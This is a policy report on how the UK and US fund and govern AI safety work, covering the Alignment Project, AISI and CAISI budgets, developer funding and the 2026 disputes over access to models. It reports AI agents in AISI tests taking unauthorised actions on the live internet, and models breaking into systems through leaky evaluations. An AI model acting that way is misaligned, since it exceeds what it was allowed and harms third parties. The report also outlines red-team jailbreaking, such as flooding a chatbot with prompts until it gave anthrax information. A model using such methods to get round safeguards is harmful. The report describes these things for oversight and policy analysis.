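DSIT pays monthly in arrears and can change the scope of the work or the size of the grant. Either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice. The department can also demand its money back if, among other things, someone on the recipient's staff brings it into disrepute. That clause is presumably meant for misconduct, but it is loosely worded, and a team whose findings embarrassed AISI might worry that it could be used against them.

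The timetable is also tight. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. Four months may be enough for an experiment on an existing model, but it is very little time to develop a new theory, which is the aim of several of the fund's disciplines, such as mathematics and learning theory.

### Developers as funders

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, a little over a fifth of the £27 million and nearly half of the money added after the launch. Anthropic and the cloud computing provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) had joined at the start, and Microsoft joined at the same time as OpenAI. The February announcements gave a figure only for OpenAI's contribution, so outsiders can't work out from them how much of the fund came from AI companies and how much from taxpayers.

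OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outside researchers are better placed to explore ideas that don't fit any laboratory's plans, and that such ideas will matter most if today's methods stop working. This is a good reason to fund the work, but the $7.5 million grant also buys OpenAI a lot of goodwill for very little money. DIGIT reported that the company was close to a deal valuing it at $850 billion, and the grant is less than 0.001% of that.

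OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects that could go ahead. The dates support this for the first round, since applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced its grant, and experts had already reviewed the proposals. But the AI Security Institute told applicants that each funder could review and score applications by its own criteria. Private funders had this right as well as public bodies, and Anthropic and AWS were members of the coalition throughout the selection.

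AISI's main safeguards are the published criteria, the independent panel and conflict-of-interest checks from the first stage onwards. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps to administer OpenAI's grant. The programme also has a seven-member advisory board, whose members have close ties to the field. One works for Google DeepMind. The government's announcement lists Zico Kolter's post at Carnegie Mellon University but not the OpenAI board seat he took up in 2024. Bengio is also a member, and LawZero won a grant.

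None of this proves favouritism, since alignment is a small field and a board without connections would probably lack expertise. But DSIT describes the project as "led by" the advisory board, while the application documents leave decisions to the panel and the selection board, so it is unclear whether the advisers had any say over individual awards. AISI could clarify this by publishing who sat on each body and who recused themselves from which decisions.

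Companies might also influence which topics are studied without interfering in the selection of proposals. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers two questions, how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Research on these questions would tend to produce methods that a developer could adopt rather than investigations of whether a developer keeps its safety promises, although AISI did accept proposals on governance. A researcher who wanted to check Anthropic's claims might also decide not to apply to a fund that Anthropic supports.

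The published evidence gives no reason to think that a developer picked or blocked a project, but it can't rule out that company money makes a fund less likely to attract or support research that companies would dislike. That effect would be hard to detect even with access to the rejected proposals, because some of the missing research would never have been proposed.

Developer support for British public research has since grown considerably. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic would provide up to £200 million in model credits for a government biosecurity initiative. That is about 36 times OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project and more than the £165 million of public money that Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports for the initiative.

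The comparison overstates the companies' contribution, because a credit costs its donor less than its face value and can be spent only on the donor's own models. Credits also make the laboratory dependent on the companies in a way that a cash grant wouldn't. The laboratory is meant to identify biological threats, including those that could arise from more powerful AI, and it would use the products of two companies whose models might contribute to them. People also move between government and the companies. Reid (2026) noted in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that Matt Clifford, who welcomed the laboratory on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

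### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the government both said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. In March AISI still expected applications to reopen then. By August it had replaced that notice and said that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants.

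The promised summer round therefore did not take place. AISI gave no reason in its notice, but the first round may have used up the money. According to the home page, first-round awards total more than £27 million, which is the whole of the enlarged fund. OpenAI also described its contribution as money for projects "in the current round". If the new partners' £12 million went to first-round applicants, AISI would have needed new money for a second round and may not have found it in time.

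In October the Budget gave AISI an additional £120 million, according to Professional Security, and set up a £25 million AI and Cyber Security Challenge Fund. AISI could spend some of the £120 million on alignment grants, but the announcement did not commit it to this. AISI had invited rejected applicants to revise their proposals for future rounds. Anyone who waited for the summer lost several months, and a university can't keep a young researcher employed by relying on a round that may not happen.

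### Systemic Safety grants and the Challenge Fund

AISI ran two smaller programmes before the Alignment Project. Its Systemic Safety grants funded research on the effects of using AI in hospitals, financial markets and other systems society relies on. The government set aside £8.5 million for these grants, with £4 million for the first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*.

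UK research councils ran the selection. More than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI made the final choice of 20, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The Alignment Project roughly reversed this order, with AISI's sponsors making the first and largest cut. External review takes longer, but it makes it harder for one institute to impose its preferences on which ideas are considered.

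One Systemic Safety grant supports work at the University of Nottingham on how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. Another went to the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and a partner company to study AI in high-hazard environments. The Executive can inspect workplaces and prosecute employers, so this grant is more directly connected to enforcement than anything in the Alignment Project. However, enforcement would probably target sites that use AI, not the developers of the models.

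The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025 with £5 million, according to the UK government. It offered universities and non-profits between £50,000 and £200,000 for work on misuse, protection of critical systems and similar problems. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Grants* asked applicants to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", which is a direct test of additionality. However, applicants have a strong incentive to say their research meets this condition, and reviewers can rarely check. AISI also told applicants that it might use their research to test real models, so a successful method could reach developers through AISI's evaluations where the companies had agreed to take part.

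### Programmes in North America and the EU

The US National Science Foundation took a different approach to the risk of paying for ordinary product research. Its 2023 call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with a planned budget of $20 million, excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better general performance. Under that rule, the Stanford team would have had to show that its algorithm's main purpose was predictability and that faster training was incidental. The foundation also shared the cost with private partners, but these were two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, rather than companies selling the systems under study.

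DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, buys research to a specification. In its programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), teams developed defences against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool a model. Contributors from IBM, the University of Chicago and Google Research helped produce a test bed and tools that anyone can use. A later programme, SABER, aims to build a red team for battlefield AI systems. Its findings would matter to a military customer deciding whether to field a system, which makes the programme closer to a purchase condition than a research grant.

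Canada's AI safety institute began in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It supports independent research through CIFAR, a research charity, and projects on government priorities through the National Research Council. Amii (2026), a research institute in Alberta, reports that four Canadian researchers in the Alignment Project received their grants through CIFAR's programme. The Alignment Project is therefore partly a shared application process for several separate budgets. The EU pays for research on trustworthy AI through Horizon Europe, its general research programme, and contracts separately for evaluations under its AI Act.

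| Programme | Amount | Funder | Recipients | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK) | £27 million; £50,000 to £1 million each | Governments, companies and charities | Universities, non-profits and companies | On DSIT's grants, non-commercial work, regular reports and a free licence for the government; other funders may differ |
| Systemic Safety grants (UK) | £4 million in the first phase; up to £200,000 each | UK government | Universities, companies and a regulator's research centre | Research on risks to society and infrastructure |
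| Challenge Fund (UK) | £5 million; £50,000 to £200,000 each | UK government | Universities and non-profits in any country | Work that would not otherwise happen; progress reports |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20 million planned | National Science Foundation and two philanthropic organisations | Mainly universities | Safety must be more than a by-product of better performance |
| GARD (US) | Set by contract | DARPA | Universities, companies and research institutes | Delivery of the contracted research |
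| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years for the whole institute | Canadian government | Researchers, through CIFAR and the National Research Council | Independent and government-directed work run separately |
| Horizon Europe research on trustworthy AI | Set call by call | EU | Mostly groups from at least three countries | Open access to peer-reviewed papers |

### Effects on developers and regulators

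None of these programmes requires a frontier developer to submit a model for testing, adopt a finding or delay a launch. A company's research arm may take part, as Google's did in GARD, but its duties concern the research project, not the company's commercial models. Under DSIT's standard agreement, recipients must confirm that the funded work is not an economic activity, so the grant could hardly pay for tests of a product that the recipient sells. In the Alignment Project, developers pay into a public fund, whereas under most proposals for conditional funding they would receive public money. The published terms place no obligations on them in return for their contributions.

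The links to regulation are almost as weak. The Alignment Project's criteria mention regulatory needs, and DSIT's licence would let the department pass useful methods to a regulator, but no regulator has to consider them. One applicant asked how the AI Security Institute (AISI) would make the research practical for regulators and developers and accessible to the public. AISI pointed to the criterion on actionable results and conceded that it had given no specific measures on accessibility.

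AISI has announced the numbers of applicants, countries and awards, which measure interest in the money rather than what it achieved. Recipients of an Alignment Project grant must submit a final report on their findings, and AISI's team checks whether they delivered what they had agreed, but a team could deliver every promised paper without any developer changing how it trains a model. Projects can last up to two years, so some will not finish until 2028.

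It is also uncertain how much of the funded research would have happened without the grants, but AISI is in a good position to find out. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 teams that got no grant from it, and the Systemic Safety programme shortlisted 62 that got none from that programme. Their proposals had passed the same early reviews as the winners'. In two years, AISI could ask these teams whether they did the research anyway, who funded it, and how much later it happened. If most of them had done it, the grants would have added little beyond speed. The comparison would be imperfect because the winners' proposals were presumably somewhat better, but it would cost very little and rely less on what applicants say when seeking funding.

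## The UK AI Security Institute: a well-funded tester without legal powers

AISI funds outside research and also uses public money to test frontier models itself. Its staff look for ways round a model's safeguards, often before the model goes on sale, and tell the developer what they find. They cannot make a developer hand over a model, repair a fault or delay a launch.

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute in November 2023 at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute had about 100 employees by May 2026, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

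### Closer to the Prime Minister

In 2025 AISI was a directorate of DSIT. The law firm Osborne Clarke expected it to become an arm's length body (*Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem*, 2025), which would have put some distance between its scientists and ministers. Andy Burnham, who became Prime Minister in July 2026, instead brought it closer by moving responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (UK government, *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*).

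AISI's scientists now have ready access to the top of government. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and he cited the letter to a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the directors saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

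The same government also wants the companies' help with economic growth. In February 2025, DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both AISI's change of name and a new agreement with Anthropic on AI and growth. Ministers who want a company's help have a reason to prefer that their testers stay on good terms with it.

Parliament could act as a counterweight, but MPs have had trouble getting AISI to meet them. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then proposed a date when the members would be away.

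### How many years the money has to last

Newspapers quote several figures for AISI's funding, and they cover different periods. The best known is £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review, which set government budgets several years ahead. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* lists the sum among its research allocations. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, it is part of a £2 billion allocation for the government's AI action plan. WiredGov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) gives the period for the £2 billion as the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread evenly over those years, the £240 million would give AISI £60 million a year.

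AISI's £240 million most likely covers four years, but this is not certain. The UK government's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) sets day-to-day budgets only until 2028-29 and capital budgets for one year longer. The £240 million would come to £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million a year over four. The Indian newspaper Mint puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts CAISI's at roughly $10 million, about an eighth as much, which implies about £60 million for AISI. Both figures are closer to the four-year estimate.

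In May 2026, The New York Times reported a total of £360 million in government backing, which presumably includes money from before the 2025 settlement. The total happens to equal the £240 million plus the £120 million that the Treasury added later, but the Treasury didn't announce that addition until five months after the newspaper published its figure.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the £120 million as an additional investment in testing, research and technical standards. It doesn't say how many years the money covers, although it specifies three years for a much smaller award to a new institute for AI economics. The £120 million would raise AISI's annual budget from about £66 million to £106 million if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one.

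*Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology industry's trade association techUK, welcomed the increase and noted that techUK had asked for one. Much of the industry seems to find AISI useful, or at least not threatening. Companies might feel differently about a larger budget for an inspectorate that could block their launches.

### One model's path through AISI

AISI's best-documented test is of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. The Indian Express reported that AISI has voluntary agreements with the major developers that give it access to models before deployment. Anthropic gave Mythos to AISI, the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The New York Times.

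The testers had Mythos attack a simulated company network. A complete attack took 32 steps, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It did better when AISI gave it more computing power. In Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, AISI stressed that it had told the model explicitly what to do and given it the access it needed, under controlled conditions. The result therefore shows what Mythos could do under direction, but not how likely it would be to succeed against a real company.

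AISI published these results six days after Anthropic announced the model. On 15 April two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, warned company boards in their *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. AISI gave businesses that might be attacked a prompt warning without needing legal powers.

AISI's feedback to developers is harder for outsiders to follow. The New York Times watched AISI's red team question a chatbot about making anthrax. When the model refused, the testers used a program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the newspaper that the companies try to fix such faults and report back. AISI shares much of this research only with certain companies and government agencies.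 Secrecy makes sense while an attack still works, but the case for it is much weaker after a fix, and the public still usually can't tell whether the company has made one.

### What developers changed

In September 2025, Anthropic gave one of the more specific accounts of a developer responding to AISI. It said it had given government researchers several versions of its systems during development, including configurations the public never saw, along with internal security information. The researchers tried to get round early versions of its protections, and Anthropic used their findings to change its defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. OpenAI has made a similar claim about its safeguards against biological misuse. Davies's description of companies fixing faults supports both accounts, but he was speaking for the testers, who also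 benefit if their work appears to matter.

These accounts make it fairly likely that AISI's work led to real repairs. The government's claims about AISI's general influence have less support. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) says that the time AISI's red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. DSIT calls this roughly a 40-fold improvement and mentions AISI's work with companies to strengthen safeguards. But the developers also had their own safety teams, other outside testers and commercial reasons to improve, so the figure doesn't measure AISI's contribution. Every system AISI tested remained vulnerable to some attack.

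A dated record of faults would be better evidence. Once a repair is in place, AISI could publish when it reported the fault, how serious it was, when the developer responded, and whether the attack still worked on a second attempt. MPs asked for something similar in 2024. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election?*, they wanted AISI to name the models it had tested before release, summarise the results and disclose whether it had asked for changes.

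None of these accounts describes a developer delaying or cancelling a launch because of an AISI finding. Anthropic did restrict Mythos Preview, but it did so before AISI published anything. AISI's private results could have influenced that decision, though Anthropic's stated fears are enough to explain it. The institute has never claimed a say over launches, and it told MPs in its early days that it would not take responsibility for release decisions.

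### The autumn 2026 access dispute

AISI had trouble getting access to models long before 2026. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before deployment, despite an agreement at the Bletchley Park summit. MPs wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused access.

A US export control directive in 2026 showed that a developer's willingness to share a model might not be enough to give AISI access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the directive, which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent to Anthropic on 12 June, suspending foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AISI lost little in practice. It had received both models before their release, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June, in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Washington lifted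 the controls on Fable 5 in July.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. According to TNW, the Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations had received it and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among US companies. The newspaper called this the first time a major model had been kept from AISI before launch, which is hard to reconcile with what MPs found in 2024. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the safer claim that it was the first time for an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision.

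De Zoete gave AISI's version in a letter to Byrne that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. His account makes the decision look less like a snub to AISI in particular, but it also means that AISI's skill and record were not enough to get a non-US organisation access.

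Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna followed on 22 September. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays the story, in which an unnamed senior official said this had been US policy for every new frontier model. Neither company answered ITPro's questions. British ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

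If the report is right, the White House was asking only for American testers to go first. But a developer could easily release a model as soon as the American tests finish, leaving the British testers no time to find a fault while the safeguards can still be changed.

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government had spent weeks negotiating with Washington and the developers, including at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* called the result a reversal of the White House ban, which goes further than what Narayan said. The reported White House request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model he named was Google's, so it is unclear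 from his announcement whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Announced in April, never public | Yes | AISI's published results |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Before release | A minister, in the House of Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Before public release | De Zoete's letter |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, approved partners only | None before release | The Financial Times and de Zoete's letter |
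| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none until US tests were complete | Politico, citing unnamed sources |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Autumn, restricted | Tests under way by 12 October | Narayan's announcement |

### What money could not secure

AISI had about eight times CAISI's budget when the dispute began, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers it the more capable of the two overall. It still had to wait for permission from a foreign government and a private company, either of which could refuse without breaking British law.

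AISI's funding does give it some bargaining power. It pays for skilled red teaming of developers' models, and Davies told The New York Times that the companies strengthen their systems with his team. A company that values this service has a reason to keep sharing its models, but that reason carries little weight once the White House asks it to stop, because a dispute with the US government would hurt the company more than losing AISI's feedback.

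Even if AISI had no access to a model before launch, it can test the model once it is on general sale, like any other customer, and warn people about what it finds. It may not get that chance with a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1. Developers are most likely to restrict the models they consider most dangerous, so a tester that relies on permission can lose access to the models where testing matters most.

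Even a cooperative developer doesn't give AISI everything. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. They can observe what a model does but have to guess why, and they would struggle to say whether a weakness they find will remain in the next version.

Pay also constrains AISI, though more funding could ease the problem. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. AISI depends on people willing to accept lower pay, often for a limited "tour of duty" in government, after which the companies can hire them.

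Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, concluded from the Mythos 5.1 report that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. October's announcement suggests he dismissed AISI too soon. But Narayan nearly conceded McBride's underlying point when he told reporters that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

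### Tests that reached the live internet

Red teaming can also affect people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026 AISI ran hacking tests in which AI agents had access to the open internet, and some agents took actions there that the testers had not authorised. AISI published the findings in August, and ITPro and TNW both mention them. The detailed figures come from Gollop wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, a personal website and a weak source. It reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, while five other models took none.

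According to the wiki, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers would therefore use better-protected versions. This was reasonable for measuring ability, but it meant that a public body had removed a layer of protection and then connected the agents to other people's computers.

If an agent damages a third party's server during such a test, the owner will probably seek compensation from the British government, whatever AISI and the developer have agreed. If the server is in another country, the accident could look like hacking by the British state. A budget for public red teaming should therefore cover containment, live supervision, prompt warnings to anyone affected, and compensation, as well as testers and computing.

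AISI could avoid most of the danger by testing only in closed simulations, but then it might never have seen this behaviour. The isolation can also fail. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), Anthropic traced several break-ins by its own models to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner that left supposedly closed tests connected to the internet. Agreements between AISI and developers should specify who checks for an internet connection before a test starts and who can stop the test.

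According to Professional Security, the October 2026 Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. If ministers let this unit investigate AISI's accidents, AISI would not have to judge itself. AISI deserves credit for publishing its mishaps, and an outside investigator would make it harder for AISI to stop if a future accident were more embarrassing.

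### Model credits for the Biosecurity Lab

The Treasury is putting £100 million into the AI Biosecurity Lab, a planned laboratory for detecting biological threats. The credits from OpenAI and Anthropic are worth up to £200 million, and at that value they would make up two-thirds of the combined total.

A laboratory that builds its surveillance system around one company's model can't easily switch to another. Its scientists will have written software for that model and learned its typical mistakes, and they would have to repeat their accuracy checks on any substitute. When the credits run out, the company can set the price of continued use. The lab could also lose the model, perhaps in the middle of an outbreak, if Washington again suspended foreign access, as it did in June 2026, interrupting AISI's testing. The lab couldn't use its credits on that model until the order ended.

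According to the government, the lab won't test OpenAI's or Anthropic's products, so the credits don't go to a body that examines either company. The conflict of interest is less direct. The same government oversees AISI, and ministers who want the credits to continue might prefer that a damaging report on either company be slightly delayed or softened. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and it would be hard to detect if it did.

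MPs have already questioned the government's handling of a related conflict of interest. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, took his post at the company while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government in September 2026 how it had assessed the conflict and what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic.

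The lab's partnership with Google DeepMind gives it a possible third supplier. The government could reduce the dependence further by setting aside some of the £100 million to buy competing models, testing a substitute from the start, and agreeing in advance on the price it will pay after the credits expire. It should also bar anyone who decides what AISI tests or publishes from taking part in negotiations over the credits. The government had not yet given further details of the lab when TechRadar published *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*, so these terms may still be open.

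### The case for legal powers

Labour promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), an opinion article, complained that more than a year had passed without a bill and proposed making AISI the regulator because it already had the expertise.

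Two parliamentary committees have since called for legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out that no British regulator can test an AI system before release or block its release if the risks are unacceptable, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee wants a single oversight body with the power to impose sanctions. Developers promised the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that they apply different safety thresholds and judge their own compliance.

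The business committee proposes a new regulator separate from AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, and AISI would supply technical evidence. The regulator could demand independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit deployment.

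This division is better than turning AISI into the regulator. A body that both tests models and punishes developers might defend a doubtful test because it had already fined a developer based on the result. Even with separate bodies, developers would be somewhat less frank with AISI than they are now, because its evidence could still reach the regulator. The law would have to specify which findings AISI must pass on, and it could leave minor faults that developers fix promptly to the existing informal process.

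### The case for voluntary cooperation

Ministers have defended the voluntary approach as the source of AISI's scientific strength. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, from February 2025, Kyle said that AISI's work was rooted in its partnerships with companies, and that its staff were scientists and should not be politicians. Anthropic's account from later that year is the best evidence for his view. The company provided unfinished safeguards and internal security information that a law might well have omitted.

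When asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the government also argued that most AI systems should be regulated where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This approach suits a system that reads X-rays, because a health regulator can check how a hospital uses it. It does much less about a model that helps a criminal attack the hospital, because no regulator oversees the criminal's use of the model and the hospital never chose it.

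A more difficult objection concerns American politics. McBride argued that Washington could see foreign institutes that depend on early access to American models as attempts to govern American technology from abroad. A British law requiring access would strengthen that impression and might lead developers to launch in Britain later or not at all.

How much legal powers would help therefore depends on why a developer refuses to share a model. If a company withholds a model to save time or avoid an awkward finding, Parliament could bar it from selling the model in Britain until AISI has tested it, and many companies would probably comply. If the US government forbids the company to share the model, the company will obey that order. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, organisations outside the United States had no access to it, so a British sales ban would have had no effect at that point. Legal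 powers would have helped more with the refusals of 2024 than with those of 2026, unless Britain had also reached an agreement with the US government.

The government has edged towards legislation but has not committed to it. Narayan promised in October 2026 to "legislate wherever necessary", but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers in his plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. At the end of November Burnham called for an international agreement that would let independent experts check how developers manage their risks. For now, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

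## The US testing centre CAISI: its budget and its independence from the White House

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, avoids AISI's biggest problem because most leading developers are American, so no foreign government can tell them to withhold a model from it. But CAISI has far less money than AISI, and its own government can interfere with its work in several ways. It lost two directors between April and August 2026. It also stopped publishing its research, and in November two former officials told a news agency that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

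### From "AI safety" to "super intelligence"

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* traces to President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump's Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). It kept testing models after the change, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. It published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and asked for public comments on how to deploy AI agents securely.

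CAISI's name changed again in autumn 2026, after Trump began to call AI "super intelligence". Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives the new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A bill in Congress would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The new centre seems to do much the same work as the old institute, but its stated purpose has shifted. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, told a hearing that the two had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists what the centre would do with more money in 2027. It would test commercial models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, and study Chinese models and their weaknesses. It would also promote the worldwide adoption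 of American AI and help the United States dominate foreign competitors. These aims can conflict, because a tester that is supposed to help sell American models abroad has a reason to keep quiet about their faults.

### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency. For the 2026 financial year, Congress set aside $55 million for NIST's AI research, including up to $10 million for CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received the same amount in each of the two previous years. NIST's budget office puts the 2026 figure at $11 million. Either figure is about half of one per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget.

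CAISI's $10 million is small for its workload. The centre has agreements with five developers. If each releases a model every two months, CAISI has 30 models a year to examine and about $330,000 for each. That would have to cover salaries, computing and outside specialists, and would leave nothing for work on standards or Chinese models. AI agents make testing more expensive. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that testers have to inspect every step an agent took, because it can make a serious mistake along the way and still reach a correct final answer.

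Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". He wanted it to attract talented people for short periods of government service, as AISI does.

In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations, including universities, safety groups and software companies, asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also called for more money for it.

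The Trump administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. The White House was therefore willing to favour CAISI over other work at the agency.

Congress had not settled CAISI's funding by late November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would give NIST $1.1 billion, but the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, does not list CAISI's share. A stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually keep agencies' funding close to the previous year's level, so CAISI probably still had about $10 million a year.

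### What the five developers agreed to

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs in 2024, and the department had renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Under these agreements CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release and carry out related research.

Axios reported no penalty for refusing a test and no notice period for leaving. The department's spokesperson called the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic "MOUs", or memoranda of understanding, which usually record the two sides' intentions without creating legally enforceable duties. The companies' original promises to the centre under Biden were also voluntary. A developer can therefore very probably refuse a test or withdraw altogether without breaking the law. It could also limit its cooperation, for instance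 by supplying a model only a few days before launch or withholding the version without safeguards.

Refusing a test could still hurt a company, because the Commerce Department also controls exports and used that power against Anthropic in June 2026. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* attributes the suspension of foreign access to a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology firm sued. The department withdrew them within weeks but reserved the right to revisit them. Neither account connects the controls to a refused test, but a company considering refusal knows that the department has this power.

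Companies are thus not formally required to give CAISI access, but in practice they are somewhat less free to refuse. This pressure may help the testers, but it gives the public little assurance because it depends on who is in office and what they want from the company at the time. Officials could just as easily apply it to a company that had annoyed them for an unrelated reason.

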